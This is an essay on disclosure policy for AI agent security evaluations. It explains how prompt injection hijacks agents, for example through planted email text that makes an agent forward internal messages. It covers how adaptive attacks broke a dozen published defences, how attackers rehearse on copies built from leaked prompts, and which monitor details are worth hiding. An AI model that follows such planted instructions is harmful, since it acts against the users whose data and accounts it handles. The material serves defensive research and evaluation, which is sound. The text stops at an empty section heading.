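# Publishing AI agent security evaluations: how much to disclose when attackers can read it too

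## What a security evaluation of an AI agent reports

An AI agent is a language model that has tools and permission to take actions over several steps. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can read the inbox, open an attachment, check the calendar and send a reply. A security evaluation measures how often an attacker can get the agent to use those abilities against its user. The published result is usually a percentage, such as attackers taking over the agent in 1% of attempts. Nobody can check such a figure without knowing which model the testers used, what instructions and tools it had, and what protections were in place. People who publish these evaluations disagree about how much to disclose because the same details can help an attacker.

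A security report has to describe more for an agent than for an earlier AI system. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent needs. An incident in an older system may consist of one input and one output, while an incident in an agent runs through a chain of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory reads. A second run of the same task may also go differently.

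### The agent, its configuration and the attack

The model is only one part of an agent. The harness is the software that runs the agent by connecting the model to its tools and passing each tool's result back to the model until the task ends. The operator, usually a company building a product on the model, writes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before any user message. Tool definitions list the available actions and the information each one needs. Permissions determine which of those actions the agent may take without a person's approval. A safeguard is a protection outside the model, such as a classifier that screens text or actions for danger, a permission rule, or a step that requires a person's confirmation. The configuration is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour in a test, from the system prompt to the settings.

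Most published evaluations of agents concern prompt injection, also called agent hijacking. The attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, to make the agent act for the attacker. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise new mail, and one message, from a stranger, includes a line telling the assistant to end the summary with a joke about penguins. The harness puts the text of the messages into the same input as the system prompt and the user's request, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell the stranger's line from a genuine instruction. The injection has worked if the summary ends with a penguin joke.

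Hidden text can make an AI assistant misuse its ability to send email. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example in which such text makes an agent forward a month of internal messages to an outsider. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards.) The attacker does not have to choose a victim, since one email can go to a thousand inboxes.

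Testers can replay a fixed set of attack texts against every agent, or they can use adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the particular system. Fixed sets become less informative as agents improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so their scores had no room to improve. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses that those tests no longer showed.

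### Three kinds of published claim

The most familiar kind of claim is a developer's claim that its own agent resists attack. In an example from Anthropic's card, the company ran Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 test environments, with ten attack attempts in each. The attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with "auto mode" on. Auto mode combines probes, which check incoming tool results for planted instructions, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The developer knows the whole configuration and can test it in ways no outsider can, but it also chooses the test and sells the product. In this case the attacks came from earlier work against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the zero success rate applies to attacks that nobody had rewritten for Fable 5.1.

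A researcher who claims to have broken a named agent is making a different kind of claim from an evaluation that reports an attack success rate, and the two can appear to conflict. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes such a case from August 2026 involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each against auto mode and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a targeted attack on the same product that succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time, on a small sample. Both figures can be correct. Rehberger showed that a working attack exists, which refutes any claim of immunity, but his success rate describes only that attack and is little guide to how often an ordinary user would run into trouble. Heaton does not call the commissioned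 test dishonest, but he objects that it supported a much narrower claim than a buyer would take from it.

Outside evaluators compare several agents on one test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs a prompt injection benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which it selected from entries to its public competitions. According to Anthropic's card, an attacker with 15 attempts found a working attack 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer. Most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. The configurations differed, however. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard blocking classifiers but without safeguards specific to prompt injection. It tested the rest, as Anthropic understands it, through public endpoints that may or may not have had extra safeguards. A gap this wide probably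 reflects a real difference between the models, but readers can't tell how much of it comes from the different configurations.

### What a report could contain

Several recent papers propose reporting templates that overlap heavily. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the system version, sampling settings, policies, tools and rate limits. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds the threat model (what the attacker can do and reach), the scenarios, and examples of failed runs. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) includes permissions and the starting state of the agent's memory, because an agent with the same model and prompts can behave differently when its memory or a tool's response changes. The table covers the main items.

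| Item | What it tells a reader | What it might tell an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model version | Whether the result applies to the model now on sale | Which known attacks are worth trying |
| System prompt | What standing instructions the agent had, including any warning about planted text | The wording an attack has to get around |
| Tool definitions | What the agent was able to do | Which actions are worth hijacking, and how the agent calls them |
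| Permissions | Which actions needed a person's approval | Which actions go through with nobody watching |
| Safeguards, on or off | Whether the rate belongs to the bare model or to the product | Which layers an attack has to pass |
| Sampling settings | How much results should vary between runs | Very little |
| Number of attempts | Whether two rates are comparable | How far persistence pays |
| Scoring rule | What counted as a success | Which partial successes the testers ignored |
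| Scenarios | Whether the test resembles the reader's own use | Which situations nobody tested |
| Attack texts | How strong and how varied the attacks were | Attacks ready for reuse |
| Transcripts | Whether the scoring was right, and where the agent went wrong | How the agent reacts to an attack that nearly works |

A model's name alone may not identify the version tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5.1 followed about twelve weeks later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, so a result for "Claude Fable" could refer to any of three models released within five months. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes the question of whether testers used a different version from the one the developer released.

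Even a result reported under an exact version number can mislead, because a different model may have answered some of the requests. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers requests to Fable 5.1 that certain classifiers flag. In one coding test without the probes, a strong automated attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. The older model handled about 64% of the requests, and all the successful attacks came through it. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 56.87% is a fair figure for the product in that configuration, since users get the same substitution, but it would be badly wrong as a measurement of Fable 5.1 itself. Readers can only know this because Anthropic published the detail.

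Errors in settings are harder to notice. Sampling settings control how much chance enters into the model's choice of each next word, and many models also have a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Gray Swan discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier system cards had used thinking, because a default had changed in Anthropic's interface. No reader of the cards could have caught the error. A record that the software writes during each run offers some protection. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, a September 2026 paper on testing defences, pairs every run with a file that lists the model, the defence, the software versions and a digital fingerprint of the attack set.

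The scoring rule can affect the reported rate as much as the choice of model does. *Connecting the Dots* distinguishes influence on the model, redirection of the agent, and verified impact on a system. In the email case, these might be a draft that follows the planted line, a call to the "send" tool, and a message that arrives at the attacker's address. From the same runs, a tester who counts drafts will usually report a higher rate than one who counts deliveries.

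### Attempts, scenarios and repetition

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reached the goal. A report has to specify which, because the two can differ widely. In another of the coding tests in Anthropic's card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 without the probes, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, so a report could accurately give the rate as 9% or 78%. Evaluators sometimes print the unit beside the number. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results, gives some benchmarks as the chance of a break within one attempt and others as a share of runs.

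A low rate per attempt can also hide a high risk over many. Take an invented agent that gives way in 1% of attempts. It resists a single attempt with probability 0.99. If attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, it resists a hundred in a row with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. For a success rate p and k attempts the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With the same 1%, ten attempts give about 10% and two hundred give about 87%.

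Real attempts are not independent, mostly because scenarios differ in difficulty. If an attack always succeeds in one of a hundred scenarios and never in the other 99, the average success rate is 1% per attempt, but after a hundred attempts on each scenario the attacker has still broken only one. The same 1% average can therefore mean that anywhere from 1% to 63% of scenarios are broken after a hundred attempts on each. The upper figure applies when attempts are independent and scenarios are equally difficult, and the whole range assumes that the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts.

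Measured results fall between those extremes. If attempts were independent, a 9.26% success rate per attempt would give a scenario about four chances in a billion of surviving 200 attempts, but nine of the 40 survived. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model ran as a computer-use agent without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, whereas the formula predicts 99% by about the 24th. Repetition still helps attackers a great deal. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's CAISI, reports that 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80% against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

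Similar attacks also tend to fail together. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may be variations of a single attack, in which case thousands of failures are weak evidence of safety. An attacker who studies each failure can raise the odds of success with each attempt, beyond what the formula predicts from the first. However, Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make an attacker easier to notice.

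The 0.00% for Claude Code means that no attack succeeded in 720 runs, which were ten repeats of 72 scenarios. If all the runs were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. If the repeats always came out alike, the test had only 72 independent results, and the bound rises to about 4%. Either bound holds only for attacks like the ones in the test. Readers need the results for each scenario to choose between the bounds. They also need the attack texts to judge whether the attacks resembled anything a determined person would try, but those texts are the most useful items in the table to an attacker.

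Testers can record all of this without publishing all of it. For incident reports, Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between the evidence an organisation logs and the part it discloses, but they leave open which evidence should be disclosed. Testers likewise have to decide which of these items to disclose, to whom, and when.

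## The case for publishing the full configuration

The simplest approach is to publish everything except passwords and access keys. That includes the model version, system prompt, tool definitions, permissions and safeguards, as well as the attacks and transcripts. The argument for this comes from cryptography, where designers have long assumed that an opponent will learn the design.

### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

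Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. In the English version given in Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (2023), the second requirement is that the system "must not require secrecy", so that the enemy can steal it "without causing trouble". The third is that officers must be able to remember the key without notes and change it when they want to.

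Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of the tables, code books and machines, and he expressly left out the key. An army has to give its apparatus to many people, any of whom might lose it in battle. He wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy. He also defended exposing the weak ciphers then in use. He wrote that foreign enemies could exploit them all too easily, and he did not think saying so made him a bad citizen.

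The American mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because an opponent will probably find out the system eventually. Petitcolas draws a general rule from Kerckhoffs, that a system should have as few secrets as possible and that they should be easy to replace.

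An engineer can design a cipher as though the enemy had the plans and still keep them secret, so none of this creates a duty to publish. The case for publication also assumes that outsiders will find faults the designer missed. Kerckhoffs came close to saying this when he attributed the army's misplaced confidence in its ciphers partly to the lack of serious work on breaking them.

### Whether a system prompt is a key

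An operator who wants to hide a system prompt could reply that it is the kind of small, replaceable secret Kerckhoffs allowed, since it is short and the operator can rewrite it in minutes.

But a key works because the enemy doesn't know which of a vast number of keys is in use. One of Shannon's examples, a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10^26. Guessing a system prompt is much easier because the attacker doesn't need the exact wording. If the prompts in use fall into eight broad kinds, and an attacker has one attack that works against each, the attacker needs at most eight tries. Shannon allowed uncertainty about the system to count as part of the key, but uncertainty about the prompt adds very little to it.

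Replacing the prompt is also less useful than replacing a key, because a new key shuts out whoever stole the old one, while a reworded prompt may still fail against an attack that beat the previous wording. The operator has to test it to find out. Every user of the product also shares the same prompt, and Kerckhoffs expected secrets shared this way to escape, so on balance a system prompt is much more like a design than a key.

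OWASP, a security community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, reaches a similar conclusion in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. It says the system prompt "should not be considered a secret", and that operators should not use it as a security control. Passwords should be stored where the model cannot reach them, and ordinary software outside the model should control permissions. If an operator can't publish a prompt because it contains a database password, the mistake was putting the password there. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules in a prompt just by using the product.

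OWASP still treats disclosure as a risk. In one of its examples, an attacker reads the daily transaction limit in a bank chatbot's prompt and looks for a way to exceed it. OWASP (2026) announced the 2026 edition of its list in September, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that this edition renamed the risk "hidden context exposure". The new category also covers tool definitions and retrieved documents, according to SecureFlag, a security training company. Operators should assume that attackers can discover all of this. Exposure becomes a security matter when it reveals secrets or details that "materially increase attacker capability", and people who favour withholding could reasonably quote that qualification.

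### What readers lose when testers withhold details

A security claim is worth more if someone else could show it to be wrong. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (Nguyen and Husain, December 2025) reports 13 attacks on a mock university records system run by seven cooperating agents. Nguyen and Husain built the system on two harnesses, AutoGen and CrewAI, and tried five models on each, including GPT-4o and Grok 2, for 130 cases in all. The agents refused in 52.3% of cases on AutoGen and 30.8% on CrewAI. The paper lists the exact version of each model and prints every attack prompt, which gives others enough to test these results.

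Nguyen and Husain conclude that more than half of the malicious prompts succeeded. Readers who go through the attacks can see two problems that they could not have seen from the headline percentage alone. The twelfth attack is a baseline check that asks for legitimate student data, so an agent that answers has not obviously been hijacked. There was also only one case for each combination, and Grok 2's refusal rate of 15.4% on CrewAI means two refusals out of 13. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can drop the twelfth attack or repeat the others.

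Buyers need the same details to compare products, because two vendors' attack success rates may come from different configurations, as the rates in Gray Swan's benchmark did.

Missing details can also make agents look less secure than they are. In 2026, researchers rebuilt published attacks on AI-assisted GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs in which an agent sorts bug reports or reviews code. They report that attack descriptions are often incomplete and that most of the attacks fail in practice. For an attack to work, the attacker must have permission to start the job, the planted text must reach the model, the model must follow its instructions, and the agent's credentials must allow serious damage. By their account, one security company claimed success with four coding tools but demonstrated it on only one and released no steps for reproducing the rest. Another team got an agent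 to reveal private code, but only because the operator had given the agent read access to all of an organisation's repositories, whereas the default credential covers a single repository.

These researchers want reports to include the exact model, harness, credentials and network restrictions, along with the full attack text and the failed attempts. When they say "most," they are partly inferring, because hundreds of the reported flaws came from a program that scanned workflow files, and its developers had not tried the attacks on live repositories. Still, a vendor whose product is wrongly reported as vulnerable has as much reason to want the configuration published as a customer who is wrongly told that a product is safe.

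Other operators could also use the information. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, point out that failures may carry over from one AI model or system to another. Operators can't work out what to change from a percentage alone, but if testers publish the configuration in which an agent failed, an operator with similar tools and permissions can check its own product.

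The remaining argument, long made in software security, is that secrecy protects weak vendors. Supporters of full disclosure hold that whoever finds a flaw should publish the complete details to everyone at once. Many did so on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, partly because companies had ignored private reports. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in 2007 that vendors treat flaws largely as a public relations problem, so publicity pushes them to fix the flaws. AI agent vendors face a similar incentive. When vendors hide their methods, one that tested its agent poorly can advertise the same 1% as one that tested hard, so the careful vendor gets little reward for the extra work.

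### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Security researchers apply Kerckhoffs's principle to testing by assuming that the attacker knows the defence. Testers who follow this rule use adaptive attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used them to bypass eight defences, with success rates consistently above 50%.

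The best-known case is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated attackers proposed a text, received feedback on how it had done, and tried again. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

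In the table, the rate for the seven defences tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro is the share of scenarios that the attacker broke, with up to 800 attempts at each. The fixed-attack figures for those seven come from re-runs by Nasr and colleagues and are not the rates that the defences' developers first reported. RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules, and the other ten protect against prompt injection.

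| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | No re-run given | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | No re-run given | 100% |
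| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | No re-run given | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 2% (as first reported) | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a classifier | 15% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 71% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a classifier | 28% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 90% |
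| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a hidden string | Near-zero missed attacks (as first reported) | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a hidden prompt and compares the actions | 0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 89% |

A low success rate for fixed attacks may have nothing to do with the defence. When GPT-5 Mini ran with no added defence, the fixed attack never succeeded, but the adaptive attacker broke 75% of the scenarios, taking a median of 58 attempts in those it broke. Someone testing a worthless defence on that model with only the fixed attack could have reported a 0% attack success rate.

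Data Sentinel and MELON come closest to giving an agent a key, because both rely on a hidden text that the attacker isn't supposed to know. The successful attacks bypassed the hidden text without having to guess it. Nasr and colleagues also measured how much knowing MELON's design helped. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios while knowing nothing about the defence, and in 95% with full knowledge of the paper and code. Publication would have weakened MELON, but it offered little protection even against the uninformed attacker.

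The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, without telling participants that defences might be running. Together, the participants broke all 29 scenarios that the automated attacker had also tried, while the automated attacker broke 69% of them. Most individual submissions failed, however, and some defences made attacks much harder. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% worked with it.

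Nasr and colleagues printed examples of their successful attacks. They acknowledge that others could misuse their method, but argue that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous", since people would keep deploying defences that only appear robust. Even so, their results are hard to repeat. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *AutoDojo* that people often helped to generate the attacks, and have released an automated, adaptive attacker that anyone can run. It is given no information about which defence is in use. In their tests, PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time.

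The testing rule alone does not require publication, because a developer can privately brief a few chosen testers. Supporters of publication reply that this lets the developer choose who can try to prove it wrong.

### Developers that already publish

Some developers have voluntarily published parts of their configurations. Anthropic began posting the system prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024, at first without the tool definitions. In May 2025, xAI put the prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are open-source coding agents, so outsiders can read their harnesses, tool definitions and built-in instructions.

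These companies evidently considered the risk acceptable, but this is only weak evidence that publishing is safe for everyone, because a company whose agent depended on a hidden prompt would be less likely to volunteer.

### When the design is not sound

The main objection is that Kerckhoffs was writing about designs that could be made secure. He accepted that no cipher meeting his requirements could be mathematically unbreakable, but insisted that one could be unbreakable in practice. No language model yet resists every prompt injection. If some planted text will always work, publishing the configuration may help attackers find it faster, and the operator has no key to change afterwards.

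Supporters of full publication have a good reply when the protections don't depend on the model's judgement. In a plan-then-execute design such as CaMeL, the agent settles its list of actions before it reads any untrusted material, so planted text can't add to the list. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. But these designs suit only some tasks. For example, an agent can't plan ahead if the user asks it to do whatever an email requests.

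Limits on an agent's actions can also work. Ma and colleagues examined five defences that had almost entirely stopped the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, also withstood the adaptive attacker. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition of its list for language models, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, likewise advises operators to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls on what it can access and do. These controls are the closest thing an agent has to a sound design, and an operator can probably publish them at little risk.

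The reply is much weaker when security depends on the model's resistance to attack, as it does when the defense is a warning in the system prompt. It is weakest for working attack texts, which an attacker can reuse without understanding the configuration. Here the case for publishing depends on whether attackers would have found the weakness anyway and whether defenders can act on the information.

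Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought a cipher needed to hold for only three or four hours, because battlefield orders soon go out of date. He answered that many messages stay important for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. A successful prompt injection can also be reused. This is a reason not to rely on a hidden configuration to buy time, but also a reason to be cautious about publishing the injection's text, because a weakness in the model may not be fixed until the next model.

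## The case for withholding it

People who want to withhold an agent's configuration argue that testers should not help attackers prepare while some prompt injections still work. A published configuration helps attackers a good deal by showing which tools are worth hijacking, what makes the agent refuse or ask a person first, and which checks are missing. People can hold this view without believing that secrecy makes an agent secure.

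Some attackers read this material when they can get it. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, comments and pull requests (proposed code changes) for text that a person can't see on the page but an AI agent receives. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or only about one in every 3.3 million items. One in five attacks named the target's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's public workflow files first. But most of the attackers showed no sign of having done so. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

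### One report, many targets

Every operator with the same weakness has to respond to a report about it, because an attacker needs only one success. If 500 companies run agents on the same model and harness, and 95% of them change their settings within a week of publication, the attacker still has 25 targets and a description of their weakness.

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that this lag matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that after full disclosure, attacks came earlier in the life of a flaw. Disclosure had a greater effect when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because security staff were overstretched. The total volume of attacks did not change, however, so withholding would have delayed attacks without reducing their number.

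Agents may be more exposed to this problem than other software because so many products use the same few models and harnesses. *Blocking at the Boundary* (October 2026), a study of attacks on agents doing long tasks, calls the weakness it demonstrates "a property of the agent workflow, not of one vendor's implementation". Partly for that reason, its authors notified no vendor. A detailed report on one such agent partly shows how to attack the others, whose operators may never hear of the report.

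### Swire's model of when secrecy helps

Peter Swire, an American law professor and former White House privacy official, tried to work out when cryptographers are right that "there is no security through obscurity" and when soldiers are right that "loose lips sink ships". He drafted his model in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) and published the finished article in 2004. In it, he sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. The table gives Swire's name for each combination, with an example from AI agents.

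| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the name of a model that the vendor already advertises | Open source: the code of a permission rule that holds even against people who have read it |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the triggers of a silent monitor that flags suspicious accounts | Information sharing: a working attack that other operators could block if they knew about it |

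How well secrecy protects a system depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can share what they learn. Swire's standard example is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees the fall will walk around it and can tell others where it is. These three factors determine how closely each attack resembles a first attack, which Swire called the "uniqueness" of the defence in the 2004 article.

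Copies of mass-market software are nearly identical. Swire imagines a program with twelve possible ways in, of which one works and the other eleven make the program freeze permanently. An attacker with a single copy has an 11 in 12 chance of losing it on the first try, but with a dozen copies the attacker can try a different way on each and is certain to get in.

Swire adds another condition, which matters a great deal for prompt injection. If defenders have already fixed everything they can and a flaw remains, publicizing the flaw attracts more attackers but doesn't lead to a fix. He compares this to periods when the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent. An operator who relies on the model itself to resist prompt injection may be in this position until a better model arrives. The argument for withholding is much weaker if the operator can remove a tool or add a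 confirmation step in the meantime.

### Applying the model to an agent

The first variable, repetition, usually counts against secrecy. Anyone can open an account with a public agent and attack it many times. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post responding to Swire, summarises his view that secrecy does little when attackers can easily probe a system, and makes more sense when probing is "impossible, expensive, or pointless".

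In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a team of cooperating AI agents to attack seven models in 100 scenarios, with the external safeguards on the Gemini models switched off. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacks in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but this fell to 66% after as many as 320.

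Supporters of withholding can reply that these attempts normally take place on the developer's servers, where the developer can limit them and ban suspicious accounts. Publishing the configuration lets an attacker build a copy and rehearse elsewhere. The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004), criticising Swire's paper on a mailing list, wrote that "attacking" a program usually meant studying it on a machine he fully controlled, with web applications one of the few exceptions. Publishing an agent's configuration makes it less like a web application and more like a program on the attacker's own machine. In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) rehearsed attacks on copies of five coding agents built from leaked prompts, and the attacks carried over to the real products. The copy still needs a model, though, and if that model is available only through its developer, the developer may notice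 the rehearsal.

Secrecy is more useful for an agent that works inside one company. An outsider might be able to send it an invoice but not see how it responds, and a series of strange invoices would attract attention.

Secrecy also protects less when attackers can learn from failed attempts. In an experiment with a GPT-5-series model, OpenAI found that an attacker that could build on earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. Seeing the agent's reasoning helps attackers further. When Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash attack another copy of itself, the attacker succeeded in 39% of scenarios within 150 attempts if it could read the defender's reasoning and 27% if it couldn't. Against Gemini 4 Argon the figures were 8% and zero, but for two older models the difference was only two percentage points. The attackers in these experiments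 had live access, so the results are only indirect evidence about publishing old transcripts. But they suggest that hiding an agent's reasoning gives some protection even when anyone can attack the agent repeatedly.

Attackers can learn very little from some defences. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which a trespasser can pass many times without noticing. A classifier that visibly blocks a request is like the pit, while a monitor that quietly reports suspicious sessions is like the camera. Swire would keep surveillance methods confidential even on a network under constant attack. By the same reasoning, a silent monitor's triggers are among the parts of an agent's configuration most worth keeping secret.

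It is hard to know how much attackers are learning. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that a defender who underestimates this will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed that the amount was often hard to estimate.

Attackers can easily share a discovery over the internet, so a secret design doesn't stay secret for long. But the security experts Swire interviewed told him knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script and may be stuck if one step fails.

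Kurakin and colleagues tested something close to this by giving their attackers a store of strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model. The target was Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a limit of 150 attempts per scenario:

| Attacker | No store | Store from earlier attacks | Store built up during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% of scenarios broken | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% of scenarios broken | 66% | 95% |

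The old strategies tripled the weaker attacker's success and made almost no difference to the stronger one. Withholding a collection of attack texts would therefore probably hinder weak attackers most. Both attackers gained more from new successes against the target itself, which they could collect even if nothing were published.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on publishing AI research

Swire wrote about computer security in general. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether that field's habits of openness suit AI. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model because people might use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics responded with arguments from software security, including that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

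Shevlane and Dafoe think the arguments for disclosure work for software because a patch is usually quick to write, complete and easy to distribute. Locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. A weakness in a model that hundreds of products already use can be similarly hard to fix, at least until the developer replaces the model.

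Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares what a publication adds for attackers with what it adds for defenders. Attackers gain little if they can't use the knowledge or if they would have acquired it anyway ("counterfactual possession"). The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The weaker attacker in the Google DeepMind test fits this description. The table applies the framework's main factors to an agent.

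| Factor | How it applies to an agent | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Many can extract or infer a system prompt, but few may know a new attack | Publish the prompt, withhold the attack |
| Can attackers use it? | A working attack text takes little skill to reuse, while a configuration takes more work | Withhold the attack text first |
| Can they turn defensive knowledge into an attack? | A classifier's rules show what it will miss | Withhold the rules |
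| Would defenders have it anyway? | The developer can inspect its own product, but other operators can't | Tell the other operators |
| Would more people work on a fix? | Outside researchers need details to reproduce the failure | Publish |
| Does an effective fix exist? | An operator can restrict a tool, but can't remove the model's general weakness | Publish when there is a fix |
| Will the fix spread? | A developer can update a hosted model for everyone, but operators must change their own permissions one by one | Publish sooner when the fix is central |

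The first two factors are changing as AI improves. An attacker who can't interpret a published configuration may be able to give it to a model that can. This makes the configuration more useful to unskilled attackers, but access to such models also makes it more likely that they could have found the weakness without the configuration.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common defense of publication, that someone else would soon have published the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make, since otherwise everyone can use everyone else as an excuse.

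Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication in AI would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. This conclusion doesn't transfer directly to agents. They were thinking mainly of AI that deceives people, such as a cloned voice on the telephone, and they argue that social habits are hard to patch. They regard digital systems as the easiest kind to repair at scale, and an agent's permissions and harness are digital. They also leave out benefits of publication unrelated to security, including scientific progress.

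### What researchers keep back

According to Kurakin and colleagues, most developers of adaptive attacks already withhold their code and attacker models because of what they consider legitimate concerns about misuse. This makes it hard for others to repeat the attacks on newer models.

Researchers are most protective of material that someone could reuse at scale. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) describes an automated attacker for coding agents but restricts access to the full set of successful attack prompts and to the attacker's "memory" of earlier attacks, which is similar to the store of strategies in the Google DeepMind test. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (September 2026), a paper on planted instructions that wait for a trigger, gives only aggregate success rates. It withholds the dataset, the attack generator and all details specific to one system until the affected vendors have had time to respond.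 *Voluntary Servitude* (November 2026) prints one example from each family of attacks and keeps the complete set under embargo.

*GitInject* (2026) made the opposite choice in June, releasing working attacks on AI-assisted GitHub workflows once the disclosure period agreed with vendors was over. It argued that the configurations were already public and that the countermeasures took little effort. Nakibly and Babo likewise released every attack they found, all of them from public pages. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers could already get much of this knowledge and defenders could act on it. Neither condition clearly holds for a new attack on a closed product with no fix.

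### Security reasons and commercial reasons

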